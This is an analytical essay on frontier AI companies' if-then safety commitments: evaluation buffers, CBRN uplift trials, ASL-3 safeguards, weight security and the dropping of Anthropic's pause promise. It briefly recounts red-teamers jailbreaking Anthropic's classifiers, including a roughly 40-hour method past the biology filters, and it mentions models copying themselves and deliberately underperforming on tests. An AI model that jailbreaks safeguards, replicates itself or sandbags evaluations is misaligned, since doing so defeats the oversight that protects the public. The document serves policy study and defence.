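A model that fails a test can pass it after post-training enhancements, such as better prompts. Karnofsky therefore wanted developers to have people experienced in elicitation, or getting strong performance out of models, do the testing, and to give them enough time and resources.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of a model that it had fine-tuned for the kind of misuse being tested for and left without safeguards. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to use close to its best techniques in its tests, but acknowledged that nobody could truly put an upper limit on what a generative model can do.

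Anthropic did not fully meet this standard. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it reported that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, but these techniques were well known, and a determined attacker would have used them.

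Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. If the questions or answers were on the public internet, the model may have memorised them during training. Test designers try to prevent this by keeping their material offline.

### The safety buffer

A developer that waits until a model has clearly reached the tripwire may have no time left to build safeguards. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the "then" part of the commitment takes effect when tests suggest that the model is fairly close to the tripwire.

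He did not calculate how large a buffer should be. The following example uses assumed numbers, and no company uses it. If safeguards take nine months to build and developers test their newest model every three months, then in the worst case a model passes the alarm level just after a test. Nobody notices for three months, and building the safeguards takes another nine. The alarm level must therefore be low enough that models pass it 12 months before they reach the tripwire.

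Suppose also that the ability in question doubles every 3.6 months on the scale that testers use. There are about 3.3 doublings in 12 months, which multiply the ability by ten. The alarm level must then be about a tenth of the tripwire level. If safeguards take *b* months to build, tests take place every *i* months and the ability doubles every *d* months, the general formula is:

alarm level = tripwire level × 2^(−(*b* + *i*)/*d*)

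If the ability doubled every seven months instead, the alarm could sound at about 30% of the tripwire level. If it doubled every 3.6 months but the safeguards took 18 months, the alarm would have to sound below 2%. Testing every month instead of every three would help only a little, raising the alarm level from a tenth of the tripwire to about a seventh. Building the safeguards in advance would help much more, because the buffer would then only have to cover the three months between tests, and the alarm could sound at about 56% of the tripwire level.

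A low alarm level requires the developer to spend heavily on safeguards while models are still far from dangerous, but a high one makes a pause more likely. If the alarm in the original example sounded at half the tripwire level, models could reach the tripwire 3.6 months later, but the safeguards might not be ready for 12 months. The developer might then have to pause for more than eight months.

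The formula assumes that a model's abilities grow smoothly and that testers can measure them on a meaningful scale. But a model might improve suddenly, or its test scores might rise much faster than its usefulness to a real attacker.

Anthropic's first policy had a fixed buffer based on "effective compute", which combines the computing power behind a model with improvements in algorithms. The company planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to set the alarm level a factor of six below the danger level. A model that passed the alarm level just after one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. That left some room to continue training during the tests but little time to build safeguards, and the policy required a pause if the safeguards were not ready.

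Anthropic found that it could not measure this buffer reliably. It said in its 2024 review that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company then dropped the fixed number and asked its staff for informal estimates of how further progress would affect test results. It also lengthened the required interval between tests from three months to six for models that were improving through fine-tuning and similar methods, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

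Better tests may well be worth a longer wait between them, but that requires a larger buffer. In the example above, testing every six months would lower the alarm level from a tenth of the tripwire to about an eighteenth.

### Safeguards and delay

In Karnofsky's example, once a model reaches the tripwire, safeguards must reliably stop determined users from getting the dangerous advice and make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the weights.

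Besides training a model to refuse and monitoring its use, a developer can try to remove the dangerous knowledge, but this is difficult. Developers may not find all the relevant training data, and deleting it could make the model worse at ordinary chemistry and biology. They would also have to delete the data before an expensive training run, because methods for removing knowledge from a finished model were not well established in 2024.

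Anthropic's plans from October 2024 show how a company might combine protections. Anthropic would vary access based on who the user was and what they needed. Automated classifiers would check requests and answers in real time, and slower systems would examine conversations more thoroughly afterwards. Staff would also look for new jailbreaks and respond quickly to them. The company hoped that each layer would catch some of the misuse that got past the others.

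A developer can test such protections by red teaming, in which people try to defeat them. Karnofsky suggested that the developer accept the protections only if the red team fails. This is a much better standard than a list of installed safeguards, though it depends on the team being at least as skilled and persistent as real attackers.

It is hard to write a simple rule for protecting the weights, because one weak point can undo many good measures. RAND, an American research organisation, has published guidelines on the security needed against different kinds of attacker, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew on them. The level of security required depends on the tripwire. Protection against terrorists might be enough for the novice example, but a model that could greatly help a state's weapons programme would need protection against states.

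Under Karnofsky's rule, a developer that cannot provide these protections should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. The ban on storing is more demanding. A developer with good security can keep a finished model private while it works on preventing jailbreaks, but one with poor security has to stop before it finishes training, because thieves can steal the weights as soon as they exist. Karnofsky accepted that this would probably mean pausing development at the first warning signs.

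Such a pause lasts until the safeguards work, and some of them might need research breakthroughs. Nobody knew in 2024 how to make a model reliably refuse harmful requests without also refusing many harmless ones. A company that made this commitment therefore accepted a small chance of a very long delay.

### Outside audit

A company that writes its own commitment usually also runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. At each step it has a financial reason to reach the more convenient answer.

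The early policies contained some checks. OpenAI promised to make its reports and decisions visible to its board, and to have qualified outsiders audit its evaluations by repeating them or reviewing the methods. Anthropic promised to share test results with its board and to set up anonymous reporting for staff. It wanted external audits too, but only for the more dangerous models it expected later.

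Karnofsky thought these provisions were a start. He expected the long-run success of if-then commitments to depend on qualified external auditors and regulation.

Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised much more easily than they can judge whether those tests were good enough. In 2024 there was little agreement on what counted as good enough. Karnofsky himself described the science as immature and warned that many evaluations and safeguards might look ill-conceived within a year or two.

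### Choosing the tripwires

Companies had published their first thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky wrote that he did not mean this as a criticism, since thorough research might take years and models would keep improving in the meantime. This was a convenient view for someone with his ties to Anthropic, which the paper discloses, but he went on to suggest criteria that anyone could use to question the companies' choices:

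1. There is a plausible way in which a model with the capability, if widely available without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces.
2. Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult safeguards.
3. Without those safeguards, the possible damage is very high.
4. The description of the capability is clear enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
5. The capability might appear relatively soon.

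The second criterion excludes problems with quick and cheap solutions, which developers should adopt as soon as the risk seems plausible. A commitment is useful when safeguards are costly or take a long time to prepare.

For the third, Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. In principle, safeguards should reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. For example, a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by five percentage points is worth up to $5 billion. Nobody knows these probabilities well, and Karnofsky expected judgement to play a large part.

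To meet the last criterion, he mostly considered abilities that some humans already have. He imagined an AI model working remotely, which could write code and use the internet but not do physical work. He also left out some capabilities because another tripwire would probably give early warning of them.

Karnofsky arrived at six candidates, which vary considerably in how well they fit. Two involve chemical and biological weapons. The first is the novice example, and the second is a model that could help several moderately resourced state programmes match a well-resourced team of top experts. He found a precedent for testing the second in the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American nuclear laboratory had physicists with new PhDs try to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information.

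Two more concern cyberattacks. A model might let a moderately resourced state carry out cyberattacks as well as the best intelligence services can, or it might greatly speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws. Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker here. The 2017 NotPetya attack cost an estimated $10 billion, which only just reaches the lower of his two figures, and defenders can use the same AI to find and fix flaws.

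Karnofsky's persuasion tripwire is a model that makes professional persuasion far more cost-effective, for instance by changing many more votes per dollar than advertising does. A test for this is fairly easy to imagine, but the right response is much less clear. A ban on political persuasion could favour people who were willing to break it, so the best response might be to let everyone use the model. Karnofsky suggested that crossing this tripwire should lead to a closer review. That is a weaker kind of commitment, because the developer promises to think about safeguards without specifying them.

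The last candidate is a model that can do all the work of the main research teams at a leading AI company for a similar cost. Karnofsky estimated that such a team had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers, and that automation could amount to adding hundreds of thousands. Other dangerous abilities might then appear very quickly. He thought the world might need security against the strongest spy agencies, a reliable way to detect and prevent misaligned behaviour, and international coordination to avoid a violent race. A company can promise to wait for the first two, but it cannot arrange international coordination by itself.

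### Open weights, gradual harms and surprises

Many of the safeguards in Karnofsky's example assume that the developer controls the model, which is no longer true once the weights are public. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, he therefore considered a simple rule that a model with the tripwire capability should not have open weights. He did not fully commit to it, because open models help outside researchers, including those who study AI risks, and he thought some dangers might justify better protection for private models but not the loss of these benefits.

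An open release also needs a larger buffer, because the developer has to predict, before release, everything that people will later be able to do with the model. The developer of a private model can test it again when better tools appear and add safeguards if necessary. Meta, then the best-known company releasing open models, had said it would not publish a model's weights in some situations. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's hope that people who disagree about open models could at least discuss which capabilities should rule out a release.

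If-then commitments fit gradual harms less well. A tripwire is meant to prevent a small number of disasters, and when harm comes from many small incidents, there may be no clear point at which to act. Karnofsky used fraud as an example. If AI made it easier, banks would notice the first cases and improve their detection, perhaps with the help of the same AI, before the losses became too large. He thought it could be better to watch for such problems and respond as they arise. This works when society can see the harm and adapt in time, but some gradual harms may be hard to notice or reverse, and he did not offer a commitment for those.

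An if-then commitment cannot include a tripwire for a danger that nobody has imagined. Karnofsky's partial answer was that different dangers often call for the same safeguards, so work on known risks may also help with unknown ones. This is convincing for the security of model weights, which protects against theft whatever the thief plans to do, but less so for protections against misuse by customers. A classifier that looks for questions about biological weapons, for example, will probably not recognise a new kind of harm.

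According to The Decoder, OpenAI's 2025 framework has "research categories" for risks that the company does not yet understand or cannot yet test well. These include models copying themselves without human help and deliberately doing badly on tests. The categories give researchers a reason to study these risks, but they do not yet specify when the company should stop.

### The companies' frameworks in 2024

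Karnofsky compared his example with three companies' frameworks. All three included a tripwire similar to his for biological weapons, but they differed in what would happen if safeguards weren't ready in time.

OpenAI had the most explicit rules. It rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, after taking safeguards into account. It could release a model only if the rating was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if the rating was high or lower. A model that could help Karnofsky's novice would therefore have to stay private until safeguards brought its rating down, but OpenAI could keep working on it. The ratings depended heavily on OpenAI's own opinion of how well the safeguards worked.

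Anthropic's promise to pause was broader, because if the safeguards for any safety level weren't ready in time, the company might have to stop further scaling as well as release. A model that could help the novice would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. But Anthropic described the dangerous capability less specifically than Karnofsky did, which left the company more room to decide whether a model had reached it.

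In 2024, Google DeepMind's framework listed dangerous capability levels and a range of possible safeguards, but Google DeepMind planned to decide later which safeguards each level required. If safeguards were late, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. That wording allowed development to continue without the missing safeguards, as long as the company believed it could stop before the model became dangerous. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework.

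### What OpenAI and Anthropic now require

OpenAI replaced its four ratings with two thresholds in April 2025, and it was still applying the new framework in September 2026. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development, according to The Decoder. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy such models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

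OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had strengthened its requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means. AI Lab Watch disagreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calling the standard for High capability very vague and saying it was unclear how much assurance would be enough. Such vagueness is a serious weakness in an if-then commitment, because a company that can decide for itself what counts as adequate may never have to delay. Fortune (2025) also reported criticism of a clause about rivals that release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards.

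In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold, according to its report *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It did so after a security incident and early signs that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capability. OpenAI also said that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework and would revise the framework. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed Astra as the first model at the Critical level. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

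Anthropic has moved further from Karnofsky's original model. In May 2025, it still presented the RSP as a public promise that, without adequate safeguards, it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, requires a delay in only two situations, and both depend on competitors.

Anthropic commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least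 as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily to delay.

A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research appears to be doubling the overall pace of AI progress. A model could be good enough to help Karnofsky's novice build a weapon without meeting this definition. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against that danger and expects them to be adequate, but it does not promise to stop if they are not. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

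The current policy relies more on explanation and review. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models and explain whether the benefits justify them. If a decision to continue rests largely on the argument that competitors' models already create similar risks, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. This review does not assess whether the results were safe.

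## What happened when models neared the thresholds

If-then commitments assume that a developer can tell from its tests when a model has reached a tripwire, and that the safeguards can be ready by then. Anthropic first seriously tested both assumptions in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections.

### The activation of ASL-3

A model would reach the threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

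In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below this threshold but had already improved on harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work. The company therefore decided to give its next top model stronger protections, whether or not it had shown they were necessary. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on some of the tests. Some outside red-teamers also reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried.

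Anthropic had also run an uplift trial, which compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Novices with Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, according to a table of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The figure was 1.70 for Sonnet 4, a smaller model that Anthropic released at the same time without ASL-3 protections.

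Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 without ever determining that the model had crossed the threshold. Its policy required them for any model it could not yet show was sufficiently far below the threshold, and Anthropic said it might remove them if further testing showed they were unnecessary. The testing did not settle the question, and Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

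Anthropic therefore learned from its tests, early enough to act, that it could no longer call its model safe, but the tests could not establish that the model was dangerous.

### Trials with novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the largest laboratory trial of whether LLMs improve novices' performance in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

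The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked without human guidance. Their tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

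The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed all three. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

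The trial was too small for the effect it was designed to measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the results don't show whether AI helped at all.

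The result can be compared with Karnofsky's tripwire, for which he suggested a chance of success above 10%. In the statistical model, success on the three core tasks together was 1.32 times as likely with AI, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by these figures gives a success rate of about 9%, with a range from about 5% to 15% that includes the tripwire. The comparison is rough, since Karnofsky's novice has six months instead of 156 hours, but would also have to find the materials, set up a laboratory and carry out the whole project.

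Trials using computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that experts attempted. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

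*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these two trials and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is plausible, because a written answer doesn't teach someone to keep cells alive. But the trials also differed in their tasks, and the people in the laboratory may not have known how to use the models well. For example, about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what went wrong.

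Other laboratory trials have been very small. The table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* includes two that could not have settled much: an Anthropic trial with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with ten, in which the AI group did somewhat better.

In November 2026, some developers were still relying on written plans to assess their models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) describes a small trial of whether Reflection's new model, Beam, helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, another developer's model, did. The participants did no laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection was only starting laboratory trials, which it intended for more capable models.

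Comparing a new model with an existing one is a reasonable way to find out how much risk its release would add. But if every developer uses the newest rival model as its baseline, each model can look only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk keeps growing.

### The grey zone

A developer may be unable to show either that a model's risk is low or that it is high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone", and Anthropic calls it a "zone of ambiguity". By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not good evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

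This uncertainty didn't matter much for Anthropic's own safeguards, because its policy required it to act if it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. But Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, and uncertainty was much less useful for that. If Anthropic says only that it cannot rule out a danger, a competitor can accurately reply that nobody has shown one.

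METR's founding post of 2023 suggested that a company continuing under an escape clause should tell the authorities that its models posed immediate catastrophic risks. Karnofsky now thinks this wording was based on an overestimate of how much evaluations would reveal. He had imagined a single line that a company would cross early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance. He now expects companies to spend a long time in the grey zone, and thinks that a company that paused there would appear to be raising a false alarm.

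Better tests would narrow the grey zone, and so would a political decision to change the burden of proof. If the law required developers to prove their models safe, as drug companies must for new medicines, then failing to rule out danger would be enough to stop a release. The same test results have little effect when governments wait for proof of danger. Karnofsky accepts this, and writes that early advocates of RSPs also overestimated policymakers' willingness to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe.

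### Other companies and other thresholds

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, two months after Anthropic. It treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and activated the matching safeguards, though it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind reported that summer that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning level for CBRN weapons, which it sets below the actual threshold. It had already reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the early-warning level for cyberattacks. All three companies acted on a warning without establishing that a model had crossed a threshold.

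OpenAI was more definite about cyberattacks in 2026, when it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. One likely reason is that cyber tests can be much more realistic than biological ones. Testers can have a model attack real software on an isolated network and see whether it gets in, but they cannot release a pathogen.

Thresholds for AI research have proved as hard to judge as those for biology. Anthropic's old policy set a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In early 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. About two weeks later, its new policy dropped this threshold and kept a more distant one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024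 pace into one, according to GovAI.

That threshold may no longer be distant. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. Anthropic's threshold also involves a doubling, but from an earlier baseline, so METR's estimate does not by itself show whether the company has reached it.

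Outsiders can't easily check this estimate. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who had seen all of it remained very uncertain.

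METR's broader report of 20 November 2026 covers publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. They estimated each model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. The best models' time horizon doubled every four months on the original version of this measure, and some abilities have kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

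As models improve, they become harder to test. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, so a task that takes several days costs far more to calibrate than one that takes an hour. Many long tasks also have no answer that a computer can check.

METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that the models could not yet replace a whole research team, whose work includes deciding what is worth trying. But they also mean that the last abilities a model needs to reach the research threshold may be the hardest to measure.

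### Blocking dangerous requests

The safeguards had a more encouraging start. Anthropic's main protection against misuse under ASL-3 was "Constitutional Classifiers", separate language models that block a narrow range of harmful requests and answers. To build them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of forbidden, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, had a model generate examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those examples. The company also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and aims to fix newly discovered ones within days or weeks.

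Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which reliably unlock many harmful answers. It reasoned that someone making a weapon would need answers to a long series of questions, so a jailbreak that yields only one is much less useful. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. In a redacted version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company argued that these protections met its standard.

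Karnofsky calls the result a partial success. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to jailbreak without something like the RSP, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubted that the classifiers were much of a success. Commenting on Karnofsky's post, he estimated that someone could jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of effort. He argued that the classifiers would be a minor inconvenience to anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon, who would spend far longer on the rest of the project. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the subject and might be wrong.

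His main example was a poor one, because the jailbreak produced instructions for sarin, a chemical weapon that the classifiers were not meant to cover. But a member of the team behind it then said that the team had later found a way past the biology filters too. The method took about 40 person-hours to find and could extract information in a range of settings. The team reported it, and Anthropic fixed it.

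Forty hours is four times Habryka's estimate, but it hardly changes his argument, because a novice working full time for six months, as in Karnofsky's example, would spend only about 4% of that time on the jailbreak. However, the people who needed 40 hours were skilled at breaking AI systems, and a novice in biology may well lack that skill. An attacker also has to keep a jailbreak working through months of questions while Anthropic looks for it. Another commenter pointed out that the many failed attempts needed to find a jailbreak make an attacker easier to catch. A jailbroken model may also give answers that a novice cannot recognise as wrong.

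Some evidence suggests that ordinary refusals are weak. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But only 11% of them used Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-3, so this result provides little evidence about how well the classifiers work.

The classifiers probably stop casual attempts and make serious ones harder, but the evidence doesn't show that they would stop a capable and patient team. Making attempts harder falls short of Karnofsky's original commitment, which was that safeguards would reliably stop determined users.

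### Securing the weights

Anthropic's results on security were more mixed. ASL-3 required protection against sophisticated non-state attackers, and the company introduced more than 100 controls. These include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and allowing only approved software to run on staff computers.

The most unusual measure limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. The weights of a large model are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives the company time to notice. If the weights took up one terabyte, copying them out would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second, or about 12 days at 1 megabyte per second. When Anthropic announced ASL-3, it described these limits as preliminary and did not yet claim that they were low enough.

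Staff disagreed about what the standard required. According to Karnofsky, some thought it should stop technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without the limits on outgoing data. On 14 May 2025, days before it released Opus 4, the company amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard. A reader could fairly see this as a clarification or as the company weakening the standard shortly before it had to meet it.

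Karnofsky thinks the RSP led Anthropic to take security more seriously, but that focusing on securing the model weights may have drawn effort away from duller improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. He takes some responsibility for this because he had emphasized the weights himself.

RAND, the research organisation whose guidelines Anthropic drew on, grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. SL1 should keep out amateurs, SL3 should keep out criminal groups and insiders, and SL4 should withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable state hackers. SL5 should withstand those same hackers when a theft is one of their top priorities. As Anthropic noted in 2026, RAND calls SL5 "currently not possible" and expects that it will probably require help from the national security community.

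Anthropic's old policy left its higher safety levels largely undefined, but Karnofsky writes that people generally took them to require protection against states. The company's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

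Habryka had been telling Anthropic employees for years that they could not achieve this, and he was right. He recalls that most of them dismissed his view and told him to defer to the company's security experts. He also thinks the promise misled outsiders into assuming that American developers could keep their most powerful models from China.

### The pressure to find that no line has been crossed

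A threshold that nobody can measure precisely is especially dangerous when crossing it is very expensive. According to Karnofsky, staff at Anthropic knew that declaring a model to have crossed one of the higher thresholds could force the company to stop on its own, with great damage to its business and, in his view, little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that safeguards were on track, but he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

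This kind of pressure can affect honest people too. When a test result is ambiguous, somebody has to decide whether to run another test, which experts to ask and how much weight to give each answer. If one conclusion would halt the company, people will look harder for flaws in the evidence for it.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The safeguards were almost ready and the burden of activating them was reasonable, so the company had little reason to insist that the model was below the threshold. At the higher levels, acting on the same doubt would have required safeguards that did not exist. Anthropic would have had to stop as soon as it could no longer rule out the capability, and it might then have waited a long time for evidence either way.

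Karnofsky used this experience to argue for the revision that dropped the implied promise to pause. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but he was also describing a weakness in a policy he had helped create, and his account is believable partly because it is unflattering to his employer. His account also supports a different remedy, which is to have someone else judge whether a model is safe if the company's staff are under pressure to find that it is.

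OpenAI's decision on Astra shows that a company can resist the pressure. But a two-week pause in one kind of training is a much smaller sacrifice than the one Anthropic's staff feared.

### What better evaluations could repair

The assumption about testing failed only in part, and better experiments could fix some of the problem. A METR researcher who helped run the Active Site trial noted that four new frontier models came out during the trial (METR, 2026). The researcher proposed running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check what the quicker tests mean. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. Later trials should be easier, and adding another model costs little once the participants are there.

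The trials would probably also have to be larger. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a standard calculation shows researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is about four times as many as took part in 2025. Easier tasks or a longer trial would reduce the number needed, because more people would finish.

Trials can also reduce disagreement about risk. When forecasters saw the Active Site results and one another's predictions, their estimates of biological risk converged into a notably narrower range, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would produce this kind of agreement. But the forecasters also thought that even if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak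 would only double, which might not be enough for a government that wants proof of an emergency.

The METR researcher sees other limits. Trials with novices provide little evidence about whether AI could help a team of experts design a new weapon, which would be much harder to test. Waiting six months for a result is also acceptable only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a release, which it cannot do once it has published the weights.

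Better evaluations would do much less to support the assumption that safeguards can be ready in time. That assumption held for the classifiers, at least by Anthropic's own standard, and partly for ASL-3 security. It failed for protection against the most capable states, and with a perfect test a company would only know more precisely when it needed protection it did not have. The METR researcher advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary. Anthropic did that with its classifiers, but if RAND is right about SL5, no company can do the same alone to secure its model weights.

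## Whether one company should promise to stop on its own

Anthropic's policy implied that the company would have to stop, even while its competitors carried on, if it could not build the protections its higher thresholds called for. Anthropic dropped this rule in February 2026. Critics said it had broken a promise, and Karnofsky answered that such a promise had never been a good idea.

Part of the dispute is about whether the policy was a binding promise, a plan, or a public target. A company that makes a binding promise gives up the option to change its mind, or accepts a serious penalty for doing so, as in a contract. A company that publishes a plan states what it currently intends and stays free to revise it. A company that sets a public target names a result it will try to reach and reports its progress, and the main penalty for falling short is embarrassment.

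### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In its first RSP, Anthropic committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but it could rewrite the policy with its board's approval. The policy also allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception, saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then also acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

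In September 2023, METR proposed an escape clause with demanding conditions, which Karnofsky quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A developer could continue scaling only if it believed the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high, and only after it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It had to keep working with governments on limits that would apply to everyone, including itself. It also had to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

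In his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky suggested a shorter clause and referred readers to METR for more detailed wording. The short clause would let a company abandon its commitments if someone who did not share them was "close to building more capable models than ours". America's frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an essay by Amodei that Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. A company with even one rival that did not share its commitments could therefore use the clause at almost any time, without telling anyone that its own models were dangerous.

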